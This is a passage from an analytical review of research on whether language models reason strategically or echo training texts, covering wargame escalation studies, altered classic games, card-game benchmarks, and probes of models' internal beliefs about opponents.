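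Another possible explanation is that tuning works differently in different languages. None of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and five of the nine launched in most runs whatever the language. The biggest difficulty is that Japanese literature can't explain why Sonnet's launch rate in English runs rose from 40% to 93% after Touchent told it to reason in English.

Jensen and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only the name of the state in otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The models must have used what they had learned about each country, but a good adviser would do that too, so the difference doesn't show that they were merely echoing texts. In the sample with the extra option, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using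 nuclear weapons first.

None of this identifies the texts responsible. Researchers with access to the training corpus could estimate which documents contributed most to a model's choice of a nuclear strike, or they could train two models in the same way but leave strategic literature out of one model's training data. The second method would be difficult even for a developer, because a filter that caught only the famous books would miss most of the places where Schelling's ideas appear.

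None of the studies by Rivera et al., Payne, Jensen et al. and Touchent traced a model's choices to strategic texts or removed such texts from training. Jensen et al. say they can't explain why their models differ, because developers haven't disclosed the training data. The closest result that League and Dawson cite is about politics. Hannah Waight et al. showed in *Nature* that state-controlled media shape the text available for training, and that models answer more favourably about a government when prompted in the language of a country that tightly controls its press.

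### Playing like a person

Several experimenters have compared models with people, but playing like a person is different from understanding strategy. A model that imitates human writing should tend to play as people do, including making their mistakes, while a sound reasoner may not. Many people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that works out its best response and defects will look less human than one that cooperates.

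Lamparth and colleagues compared their three models with 214 national security experts, who played the same Taiwan crisis in 48 teams. The experts and the models played separately, and each model simulated a whole team of human players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was also the most likely to fire at Chinese vessels. It is the weakest of the three models, so its closer match to the experts is not good evidence that it understands strategy better.

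Whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo affected the choices of the experts and all three models. But the models portrayed individuals badly. Describing players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions kept what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". This is hard for the imitation account to explain too, since the training corpus surely contains many arguments between pacifists and hawks. Perhaps tuning had made the models too agreeable to write one.

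In a newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models from around the start of 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same exercises as students at American universities. The exercises covered tensions over Greenland, Taiwan and the Middle East, and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis becomes more complex.

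A simpler explanation is that the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt has each model choose for both rounds in a single answer. Each decision had three to six options, so guessing would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33% of the time, which is about the level of agreement in the second round.

They also found that about a third of the models' explanations were mainly about stability and de-escalation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn mostly threats from their training text. But their definition of that category included deterrence, signalling and the balance of power, so an argument for making a threat could have counted towards it.

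Some uses of models depend on their likeness to people. Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. The data are what players notice, what they discount and how they affect one another, and the discussion afterwards matters as much as the result. A machine that plays better than people would be a poor stand-in for them. Panda and Reddie say that treating games between models as wargaming is a "category error", because it turns a study of people into a search for the best strategy.

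Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that a model never arrives with a grudge against the facilitator and doesn't forget things the way a policy expert does. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems will probably make more decisions together, so how machines decide is also worth studying. Both sides can be right, as long as nobody uses results about machines to predict what a human government would do.

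People are most likely to confuse the two questions when experts judge a machine by how familiar its behaviour seems. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) used a wargame about an Arctic conflict between NATO allies and Russia to test an AI-powered adversary. One criterion was whether specialists would recognise its behaviour as realistic. That is a sensible standard for a training opponent, but a good imitator would meet it, and a sound reasoner might fail it by making a move that no specialist expected.

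### Separating the causes

League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate the effect of the objective from that of the menu. It would use one crisis and one fixed version of one model. Players would choose from a menu in half the games and write their own moves in the other half. Within each half, they would receive assigned goals in some games and set their own in the rest. Comparing the four conditions would show whether nuclear use depends on the menu, the goals, or a combination of the two, such as assigned goals leading to nuclear use only when a menu offers it.

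They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs, which seems about right. If nuclear use occurred in 20% of games under one condition and 50% under another, a standard statistical test with about 40 games per condition would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

The experiment can provide evidence about understanding only if it also assigns a goal that nuclear use would defeat, such as keeping the disputed towns inhabited. This would distinguish a model that considers what its objective requires, which would not escalate, from one that escalates whenever it receives a firm objective.

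Testing the effect of tuning requires a model whose developer has released both the untuned and tuned versions. The untuned version would need worked examples in its prompt to answer in the right form, and the tuned version should receive the same examples. To test the effect of the corpus, researchers could train two copies of an existing model further, which would cost less than training from scratch. One copy would be trained on the sort of material that Panda and Reddie want strategists to write, on ending wars and tolerating defeat, and the other on an equal amount of unrelated text. If the first copy escalated less under every goal and with either kind of move, the material it was trained on would be the likely reason. This would show that texts can change a model's play, but not that Schelling and Kahn caused the original escalation.

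Everything else has to stay the same, including the temperature and the method of deciding what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the dangers of wargames in which language models both play and decide what happens. A model that describes a naval patrol as a grave provocation could cause an escalation that neither player intended. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the account of events for every game, and it was also the most escalatory of the tuned players. Fixed rules would avoid this problem when players choose their moves from a menu. If players describe moves in their own words, an umpire has to judge the results, preferably a person who doesn't know which goal the players were given.

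## Whether play follows the incentives when a familiar game is changed

A good way to test whether a model follows the payoffs of a well-known game is to change them so that the usual answer is wrong but the game looks the same. For example, the standard advice for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to defect in the last round. If the payoffs are changed so that cooperating is better in every round, a model that still defects in the last one is repeating the advice without checking that it applies.

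A player who works from the payoffs should play the same way when only the presentation changes, such as the story, the names of the actions or the order in which the prompt lists them. Some models may respond neither to these changes nor to changes in the payoffs. A model that always cooperates appears to play well in a game that rewards cooperation, so researchers must also test it in a game where cooperation is a poor choice to see that its choices don't depend on the payoffs.

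Changing a familiar game is a way around contamination, which occurs when the training corpus contains the test or a close copy of it. Contamination is almost certain for the classic games, but a model that repeats the published answer to the original game will get the changed one wrong.

### Paying the responder to refuse

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposed using altered games in this way, and Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, carried out the idea with a set of tests called SILICA. It covers five kinds of game and twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the results come from 9,115 runs. Each game had four versions: the original, one with a new story and the same payoffs, one with a new story and somewhat different numbers, and one in which the published result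 no longer pays. These are the main changes in that last version:

| Game | Published result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation declines, and defection rises in the last round | Cooperating pays more in every round |
| Ultimatum game | People reject low offers | Rejecting an offer pays 40 points |
| 11–20 game, in which players request a number of points | Many players try to ask for slightly less than their opponent | The bonus goes to the player who asks for more |
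| Naming game | Groups settle on a shared name | Pairs score by choosing different names |

The ultimatum game gave the clearest results. A proposer offers to split 100 points, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. In the original game, rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who only wants points should accept any offer. People usually reject offers below about a third of the total, apparently because they resent them. If the game is changed so that rejection gives the responder 40 points, a responder who only wants points should reject every offer below 40. Only offers between 30 and 40 can separate calculation from habit, because a responder who calculates would reject them and one who follows the usual human pattern would accept them. Both would reject lower offers and accept higher ones.

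At first, each model also played the proposer, and seven of the nine never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, clearly set its threshold in the right place. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above.

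Five other models changed their thresholds. The table gives the highest offer each one usually rejected, which seems to be how Bin Tareaf defines the threshold. The correct threshold in the changed game is 37, the highest offer below 40.

| Model | Original game | Rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
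| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |

Three models kept their thresholds in the changed game, and three showed none. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

Qwen3-32B looks most like a model reciting. It had no threshold until rejection became valuable, and then it adopted the human threshold, accepting offers of 33 and 37 even though rejecting them would have paid more. Resentment of unfair offers can't explain this, because it would give a responder even more reason to reject them. But with nine offers and twelve models, one model could have landed near the human threshold by chance.

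Bin Tareaf may underrate Qwen2.5-7B by treating its move from 33 to 40 as only a partial adjustment, since a responder loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40 when rejection also pays 40. Mistral's threshold moved in the wrong direction, falling when rejection became more attractive, but it ended closer to the right answer than it began.

A simple score would have hidden most of these differences. Six of the nine offers were below 40, so a model that rejected every offer would have chosen correctly at least two thirds of the time, while the median model did so 61% of the time.

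Even R1-Distill's success is modest evidence that it understands strategy. The responder sees the offer and knows what it would get by rejecting it, so it only has to compare two numbers, without considering what the proposer believes or will do next. The proposer has to think strategically, because it must work out that a responder who can get 40 by refusing will turn down 35. A good test would be whether proposers raise their offers when they learn that responders get something for rejecting.

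### Habits that survive the change

In the altered prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, which the new payoffs favored. In the tenth, it defected 32% of the time, although defecting still lowered its score. Three of the ten models for which the comparison was possible showed this kind of last-round defection. They had apparently learned to defect in last rounds and did so even when the payoffs no longer justified it. This is a reason for caution about treating GPT-5.2's nuclear strike on the last turn of Payne's mineral race as evidence of strategic understanding, because a model that had only learned to betray in last rounds would have done the same.

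Models agreed quickly in Bin Tareaf's naming game partly because the prompt gave them a shortcut, which Bin Tareaf nearly mistook for memory of a famous experiment. In the original version, 24 copies of a model meet in random pairs, and each copy proposes one of ten names. Six models agreed on a name as soon as the scoring rule could detect agreement, and in the five with surviving records, the first twenty pairs all matched. Every copy had seen the names in the same order, and they had all picked the first. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each copy, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50.

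Asking a model whether it recognises a game doesn't settle the question either. When Bin Tareaf did this, the models' answers did not predict how they played.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, changed the incentive without changing the payoffs. Five small open models played 100 rounds with either a fixed partner or changing partners. Changing partners weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a player who betrays one partner won't face retaliation from that partner. In an earlier experiment, people cooperated 56% of the time with fixed partners and 29% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. But Gao and Raffo told the models that they were people with limited ability to calculate, and made them answer with a single letter.

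### Small models that had little chance to think

Most of the models in SILICA also had little chance to reason before answering. All twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf turned off the Qwen3 models' optional deliberation mode. The study therefore mostly compares models that answered at once with one model trained to reason, R1-Distill. R1-Distill completed only part of the tests, with 11 runs of the standard prisoner's dilemma where the others had 30. Bin Tareaf calls the result on reasoning exploratory and says that the study doesn't establish how frontier models behave.

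Another SILICA result suggests that deliberation matters a great deal. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but when Bin Tareaf told it to reason step by step, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. Bin Tareaf treats this as a sign of fragility. But defecting throughout is the textbook solution when both players know which round is last, so the instruction may have prompted the model to do a calculation it had been skipping, or to recall the textbook answer. Running the altered ultimatum game on Qwen3-32B with deliberation switched on would be an easy way to find out more.

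The failures in SILICA show that a model can have read about a game and still not use the game's payoffs when it answers quickly, but not that language models are unable to follow changed incentives.

### Changing one prize for newer models

The closest equivalent on recent reasoning models is *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models in November 2026. The models played matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, wants the two choices to match and the other, Column, wants them to differ. In the version below, Foster raised one of Row's prizes from $200 to $800. Row's prize comes first in each cell.

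| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| Row plays Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

Before the change, each player's safest plan is to choose at random with equal chances, because the opponent can exploit any pattern. The larger prize makes Top more tempting for Row, but Column can see that and will play Right more often. When Column plays Left one time in eight, Row expects $187.50 from either choice. Row should still play Top half the time, because Column's prizes are the same as before. These two strategies are the game's equilibrium, which means neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Surprisingly, then, changing Row's prize should change only Column's play.

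With reasoning on, all six models played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time as Row. In the 2001 experiment that Foster adapted, 96% of people also chose Top. The models followed the changed payoff but didn't balance Top and Bottom as the theory recommends. Top can still be the better choice. Against GPT-6 Luna, which chose Left 23% of the time as Column, Top would earn about $262 on average and Bottom about $177.

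The results for Column are better evidence of strategic reasoning, because Column's prizes never changed. A model that looked only at its own payoffs would have had no reason to play differently. Yet five of the six models played Left less often when Row's prize rose. Most of them stopped adjusting too soon and barely changed their play when the prize doubled from $400 to $800. The sixth, Nemotron, chose whichever action came first in the prompt 95.5% of the time.

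Foster also read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled answer from Gemma and Qwen, and every one from Haiku as Column, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single action. In one answer, Gemma wrote that it ought to flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Choosing a single action makes sense for one decision, since both actions have the same expected payoff at equilibrium. It becomes a weakness only when an opponent plays the model repeatedly.

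When Foster offered the models a random number generator, Haiku used it in nearly every game and Luna in most. Both then played close to equilibrium, and an informed opponent could not gain a clear advantage over either. When one prize was larger, Gemma mostly ignored the generator and remained predictable. Haiku and Luna could therefore find a sensible strategy for the altered game, and their earlier play fell short partly because they had no way to carry it out.

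This result is better than most of SILICA's, though Haiku, Luna and Flash are the smaller models in their families. The altered game also comes from a published experiment, so the models may have read about it, and their choices as Row closely resemble people's. Still, calculating the right probabilities for several different prizes requires at least a general method.

### Order, format and language

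In SILICA, changing only how a game was presented also affected play in some cases. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama-3.1's by 40 points. But presenting the same information differently shifted behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the models were told, such as their personality or the moral tone of the instructions, did so in 56 of 111.

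Changes in presentation can also affect newer and larger models. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. They described its character as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and varied only whether the description was a paragraph, a list or a table. Its cooperation rate differed by 76 percentage points between two of these formats, over 30 runs of each. The same change shifted the cooperation rate of another company's model by one percentage point.

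Repetition probably magnified the difference, because one early defection can set off retaliation for the rest of the match. A small change in the first move can then become a large change in the total, which Ye and colleagues call a butterfly effect. The difference still matters for Payne's tournament, because if using a list instead of a paragraph can change GPT-5.2's play that much, differences in the wording of the scenarios could account for some of what looked like a response to deadlines.

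The language of the prompt can have similar effects. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that in repeated games with older models such as GPT-4o, Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese. The languages ranked in much the same order across models. That consistency suggests a common influence, perhaps the training text in each language, and fits Touchent's finding about English and Japanese.

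People are sensitive to wording too. In 2004 the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that players cooperated about twice as often in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the "Community Game" as when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Foster notes that labels and positions that don't affect the payoffs also influence people's choices in games. These effects are not usually taken to show that people can't reason strategically.

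Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A player can take a name like "Community Game" as a hint about how the other player will behave, and a player who expects cooperation in a repeated game has more reason to offer it. When two actions are equally good, something arbitrary has to break the tie. Foster's results fit this tie-breaking explanation well. When the prizes favoured neither action, the three frontier models chose the first one listed in at least 348 of 360 decisions as Row. When Top's prize rose to $800, they nearly always chose Top, wherever it was listed.

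Sensitivity to order is therefore much more serious when the payoffs clearly favour one action. As Column, Nemotron kept choosing the first action even after the change in Row's prize had made Right the better choice against most opponents, which is hard to excuse on these grounds. Qwen3-14B's 58-point swing is harder to judge because cooperating and defecting are both defensible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, depending on what the player expects. The model may have no settled preference between them, but in that case it still isn't choosing for strategic reasons, whatever explanation it writes.

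### Games without a famous answer

Researchers can also generate new games instead of altering familiar ones. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a small Qwen model tables of random payoffs with no names or story. The model had answered textbook games perfectly. On the random tables, it came close to the equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Showing it three solved examples cut its success on two-action games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suspect that it was copying the form of the examples.

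They conclude that models do well on famous games because they recall them, which seems right for this model. But the random tables also required exact probabilities in a strict format, which is harder than naming the solution to a famous game. Only 8% of a larger Qwen model's answers were in a valid format, so its low score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

In the same study, Nie and colleagues trained the small model on new games with two or three actions and showed it the solutions. Its success rate on games with five actions, which it hadn't practised, rose from 2% to 61%. Reordering the actions or adding the same amount to every payoff barely changed the strategies it proposed, as one would expect if it was calculating. A language model can evidently learn a general method for such games from examples, though this one needed special training.

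Frontier models now work out unfamiliar environments without such training in the test itself. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and scores well only by using about as few moves as people do. The designers avoided words, cultural symbols and resemblance to existing games. When they released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

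By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median person. It turned each new game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that this score also required an adapter.

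Contamination is possible here in a weaker form, because developers can train models on large numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that numbering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises a similar doubt about Claude Opus 5, which made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but a much smaller one on a private set of puzzle games. On a private game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Still, the models had not seen the private ARC-AGI-3 games, so remembered solutions can't explain a score of 100%.

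These results are strong evidence that frontier models can do more than repeat familiar answers. They are much weaker evidence about strategy, because ARC-AGI-3 seems to contain no opponent that reasons about the player. Some objects pursue goals, but nothing changes until the player moves, and the foundation doesn't describe any object that forms expectations about the player. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's recorded moves. That wouldn't work in a game like matching pennies, where a replayed winning sequence would soon lose to an opponent that varied its play.

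### Unfamiliar games with an opponent

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) combined new rules with opponents who reason. It used a program that generates card games with betting and hidden information. In one game, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, can pay to bet, can risk a chip to peek at an opposing card, and loses 3 points for every King. A player who relied on a King's usual value would misjudge their hand. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

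For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the equilibrium exactly. These are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the best anyone can expect against an equilibrium player, averaged over both seats, is to break even. The five frontier models tested nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no expected loss in 99.1% of its decisions. The hardest games were too large to solve, so these figures come mostly from the easier ones.

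Resemblance to known games doesn't seem to explain the results. The ranking of the models was no clearer in games that closely resembled two commonly studied, simple forms of poker than in games that resembled them less. The ranking also held in six new games, including a market and a negotiation. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that generating new games prevents a model from remembering a solution but still lets it apply general strategic knowledge, which is what they want to measure.

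They also gave models a full description of an opponent's strategy and let them respond. On five games with exact solutions, three frontier models earned almost exactly as much as the best response would have. The older Llama 3.3 scored only about halfway between the worst response and the best. This is the clearest evidence here that strong models can find a best response in an unfamiliar game once they know what the other player will do. In a crisis, however, a government has to infer its opponent's strategy from a few ambiguous moves. An equilibrium player can also break even without inferring anything about its particular opponent.

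## Whether models form and use beliefs about an opponent

A government in a crisis has to infer what its rival wants, believes and will do, and, as Jervis argued, the right move depends on the answer. A model that only reproduces strategic phrases doesn't need to represent any of this. It can write that an adversary is testing its resolve because accounts of crises contain many such sentences. If a model keeps track of its particular opponent and plays differently because of what it has learned, that is strong evidence that it does more than echo texts.

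The forecasts in Payne's nuclear tournament couldn't provide that evidence, because he didn't compare them with a simple rule. Other researchers have looked for it in small games, where they know exactly how the opponent works, and in the models' internal activations.

### Exploiting a predictable opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, no move is better than another until a player learns something about the opponent. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models, all now several generations old, play 50-round matches against two programs. The first program usually repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats its last one (from rock to paper, for example). The second usually repeated its move after a loss, and after a win it switched to the move that its last one beats (from rock to scissors). People beat the first program by about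 two wins per match and the second by about six. The models beat the first by 4.5 wins on average and lost to the second by 6.4.

A fixed habit could explain both the models' success against the first program, which looks like adaptation, and their results against the second. Zheng and colleagues found that after a loss, the models mostly switched to the move that their last one would have beaten, whichever program they faced. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper, and plays scissors next out of habit. The first program repeats paper and loses, while the second switches to rock and wins again. A model with this habit will tend to beat the first program and lose to the second without any idea of which one it is playing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worst, losing to the second program by an average of 20 wins. But each model played each program only three times.

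Newer models do much better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games against 15 programs, and compared them with 411 people who had faced the same programs in an earlier experiment. Against programs with fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found the patterns sooner than people did and won more often. Neither the people nor the models could exploit the most complex pattern. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as its games went on, perhaps because it couldn't use the growing record of past rounds.

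To learn what the players might be tracking, Wang and colleagues searched for simple programs that could predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and revises programs. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models counted how often each move followed each previous move, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. These programs are only hypotheses, since a program can predict a player's moves without working as the player does. None of the programs allowed for an opponent who was also studying the player.

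*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case. Its rock-paper-scissors opponents reasoned at three depths, and the deepest took into account what the player expected it to do. People scored slightly worse against deeper opponents, while GPT-5 scored better against them and outscored people at every depth. In a second game, where an employee chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect, GPT-5 did only about as well as people.

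The older models' results in the second game show that a better score doesn't prove a model anticipated its opponent. DeepSeek's chat model, playing the employee, worked in only 1.4% of rounds. When Sohail and colleagues had it predict the employer's choice first, its average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points per round, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher when it had to predict, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Asking for a prediction may have helped mainly by breaking a habit that the employer could exploit.

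### How to read a belief from activations

Since play can mislead in this way, some researchers look inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple predictor that estimates a hidden fact from those numbers.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes on three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their three games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B over several rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. They trained the probe for this game in four steps:

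1. They generated 4,000 games with random payoffs and random opponents, and wrote each game's payoffs and past moves into a prompt.
2. They ran the model on each prompt and saved the activations of one middle layer at the last point before the model answered.
3. The probe multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results to estimate how often the opponent plays A. Using 65% of the games, they adjusted the weights to bring the estimates closer to the truth. The model itself didn't change.
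4. They used another 15% of the games to choose settings, such as which layer to read, and the last 20% to test the probe.

If the probe is accurate on games it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain information about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues call this information an internal belief, a term that doesn't imply consciousness.

However, a probe might do the inferring itself. If the activations held only a copy of the past moves, the probe could learn to count how often the opponent played A. To check, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the payoffs and moves. It estimated the opponent's probability of playing A nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe's success on that task shows little more than that the model retains the record of past moves. For two harder quantities, the game's equilibrium and which of two types the opponent belonged to,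 the predictor did no better than chance and the probe did clearly better, so the model must have done some of that calculation.

Even then, the model may not use the information. An officer might keep a report on the enemy's plans in a drawer and never read it. Someone who searched the desk would find the report but couldn't conclude that it had influenced the officer's orders.

Steering can test whether the information a probe detects influences the model's choices. The probe's weights show which changes to the activations would raise its estimate. An experimenter makes those changes while the model is running, without changing the prompt, and checks whether the model's choice changes. Sobotka and colleagues compared the steered choices with the ones the model made when the opponent actually played as the raised estimate implied. In the A-or-B games, steering brought the model's play closer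 to this benchmark in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a poker game, the figure for gpt-oss was near 50%.

The internal beliefs therefore influence play, but apparently not much. The model may make little use of the beliefs it forms, or it may use a version stored differently from the one the probe found. A weak steering effect is consistent with both explanations.

### What the models registered, said and did

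Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models directly about the hidden facts. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tasks: estimating the opponent's strategy, finding the equilibrium, guessing a rival's card in poker, and identifying the odd one out in The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. The models' answers were better only at guessing the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder, untrained readout. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on many solved examples and the models answered without practice. Still, it suggests that a model's answers can understate the information it holds internally about its opponent.

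A good player also has to revise its estimate by the right amount. In one version of the game, the prompt specifies that the opponent is one of two types, the first playing A 28% of the time and the second 63%. The second type is 2.25 times as likely to play A, so by Bayes' rule each A should multiply the odds on that type by 2.25. Starting from even odds, one A should raise its probability to 69%, and a second to 84%. Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount early in the game, but too little later on. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual revisions and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly.

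The study's most striking result is about payoffs. These are the payoffs in the prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print as an example, with the model's points first:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 4.2, 6.5 | 4.4, 8.9 |
| Model plays B | 9.6, 3.8 | 7.9, 5.3 |

Across 1,000 games with random payoffs, each model would have earned more about 95% of the time if it had played the best response to its own internal belief. Llama's actual play took it only 34% of the way from random choice to perfect play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

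The 95% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts even tiny gains. The comparison uses the probabilities the model gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 99% chance would still count as having room to improve.

The printed example also shows that some of the loss has nothing to do with beliefs. B earns the model more than A whatever the opponent does, so a model that plays A has failed to compare payoffs, not to act on a belief. With random payoffs, about half of all games should have an action like this. If the 7.9 were a 2.9, B would be better only if the opponent played A more than about 22% of the time, so the opponent's choice would matter. The 95% figure pools both kinds of game. Analyzing only the games in which the opponent's choice matters would better measure the gap between belief and action.

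Another part of the gap comes from a preference for the letter A. The model often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to its internal belief, but gave B much less when B was. It still favored A when the prompt listed B first.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between what they believe about an opponent and how they play. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't probe closed models, so they compared GPT-5.4 mini's play with the beliefs it stated. In games with two actions, the model would have done better by following its stated belief in only 8.5% of cases. This rose to 28.1% in games with three actions.

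### When the model can reason first

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found a much closer link between belief and action. They had a fairly small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, 50 against each of five programs. One program always cooperated, another always defected, a third chose at random, and a fourth played Tit for Tat. The fifth, called Grim, cooperated until the model first defected, then defected in every remaining round. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the model saw only the last ten.

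They cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence and had the model answer two multiple-choice questions, one about which kind of opponent it faced and one about whether to cooperate or defect. They used the probabilities it gave to the options to track how its belief and intended action developed. These beliefs are answers to a question, so they are closer to the verbal reports in the previous study than to what a probe measures.

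The model's belief about its opponent tended to settle before its choice of action. Belief typically settled 29% of the way through the trace against the program that always defected, and 88% of the way through against Tit for Tat. The action settled at about 98%. For all five opponents, shifts in belief also predicted later shifts in action better than the reverse. This pattern would appear if the model first worked out whom it was facing and then chose a response, but belief could also come before action without causing it.

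Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested for causal effects within the trace by deleting one sentence at a time and measuring how much the deletion changed the model's predictions of the rest. In one round against the program that always cooperated, deleting the remark that the opponent "has been consistently choosing Cooperate in almost all rounds" changed the model's predictions for the later sentences in which its belief settled. But the test measures effects on the wording of the trace and doesn't show that the model would have chosen a different action.

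The table compares the model's answers before it had reasoned at all with its answers at the end of the trace.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | After | Probability of best action, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

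Reasoning seems to have helped against four of the five opponents, but defecting is the best reply to the first three in the table, and to Grim once someone has defected against it. A model that always reasoned its way to defection would therefore improve against all four, whatever it believed about them. The tested model rarely identified the random program, yet it still gave the best action a probability of 87%. Tit for Tat is a better test because cooperating is the better choice against it, and reasoning halved the probability the model gave to the best action there. The model's beliefs did make a difference, though, since it tended to cooperate in rounds where it ended up correctly identifying Tit for Tat.

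The model often identified the opponent's strategy correctly and then changed its answer. In 94.6% of the Tit for Tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, it had given the right one earlier in the trace. In one of these rounds, it had settled on Tit for Tat by about sentence 50. At sentence 67, it returned to an old defection in the record, and by sentence 75 it had abandoned Tit for Tat and begun to lean towards defecting. The 94.6% may overstate how often the model abandoned a settled answer, because its answers could change sharply from one sentence to the next and some of the correct ones may have been brief.

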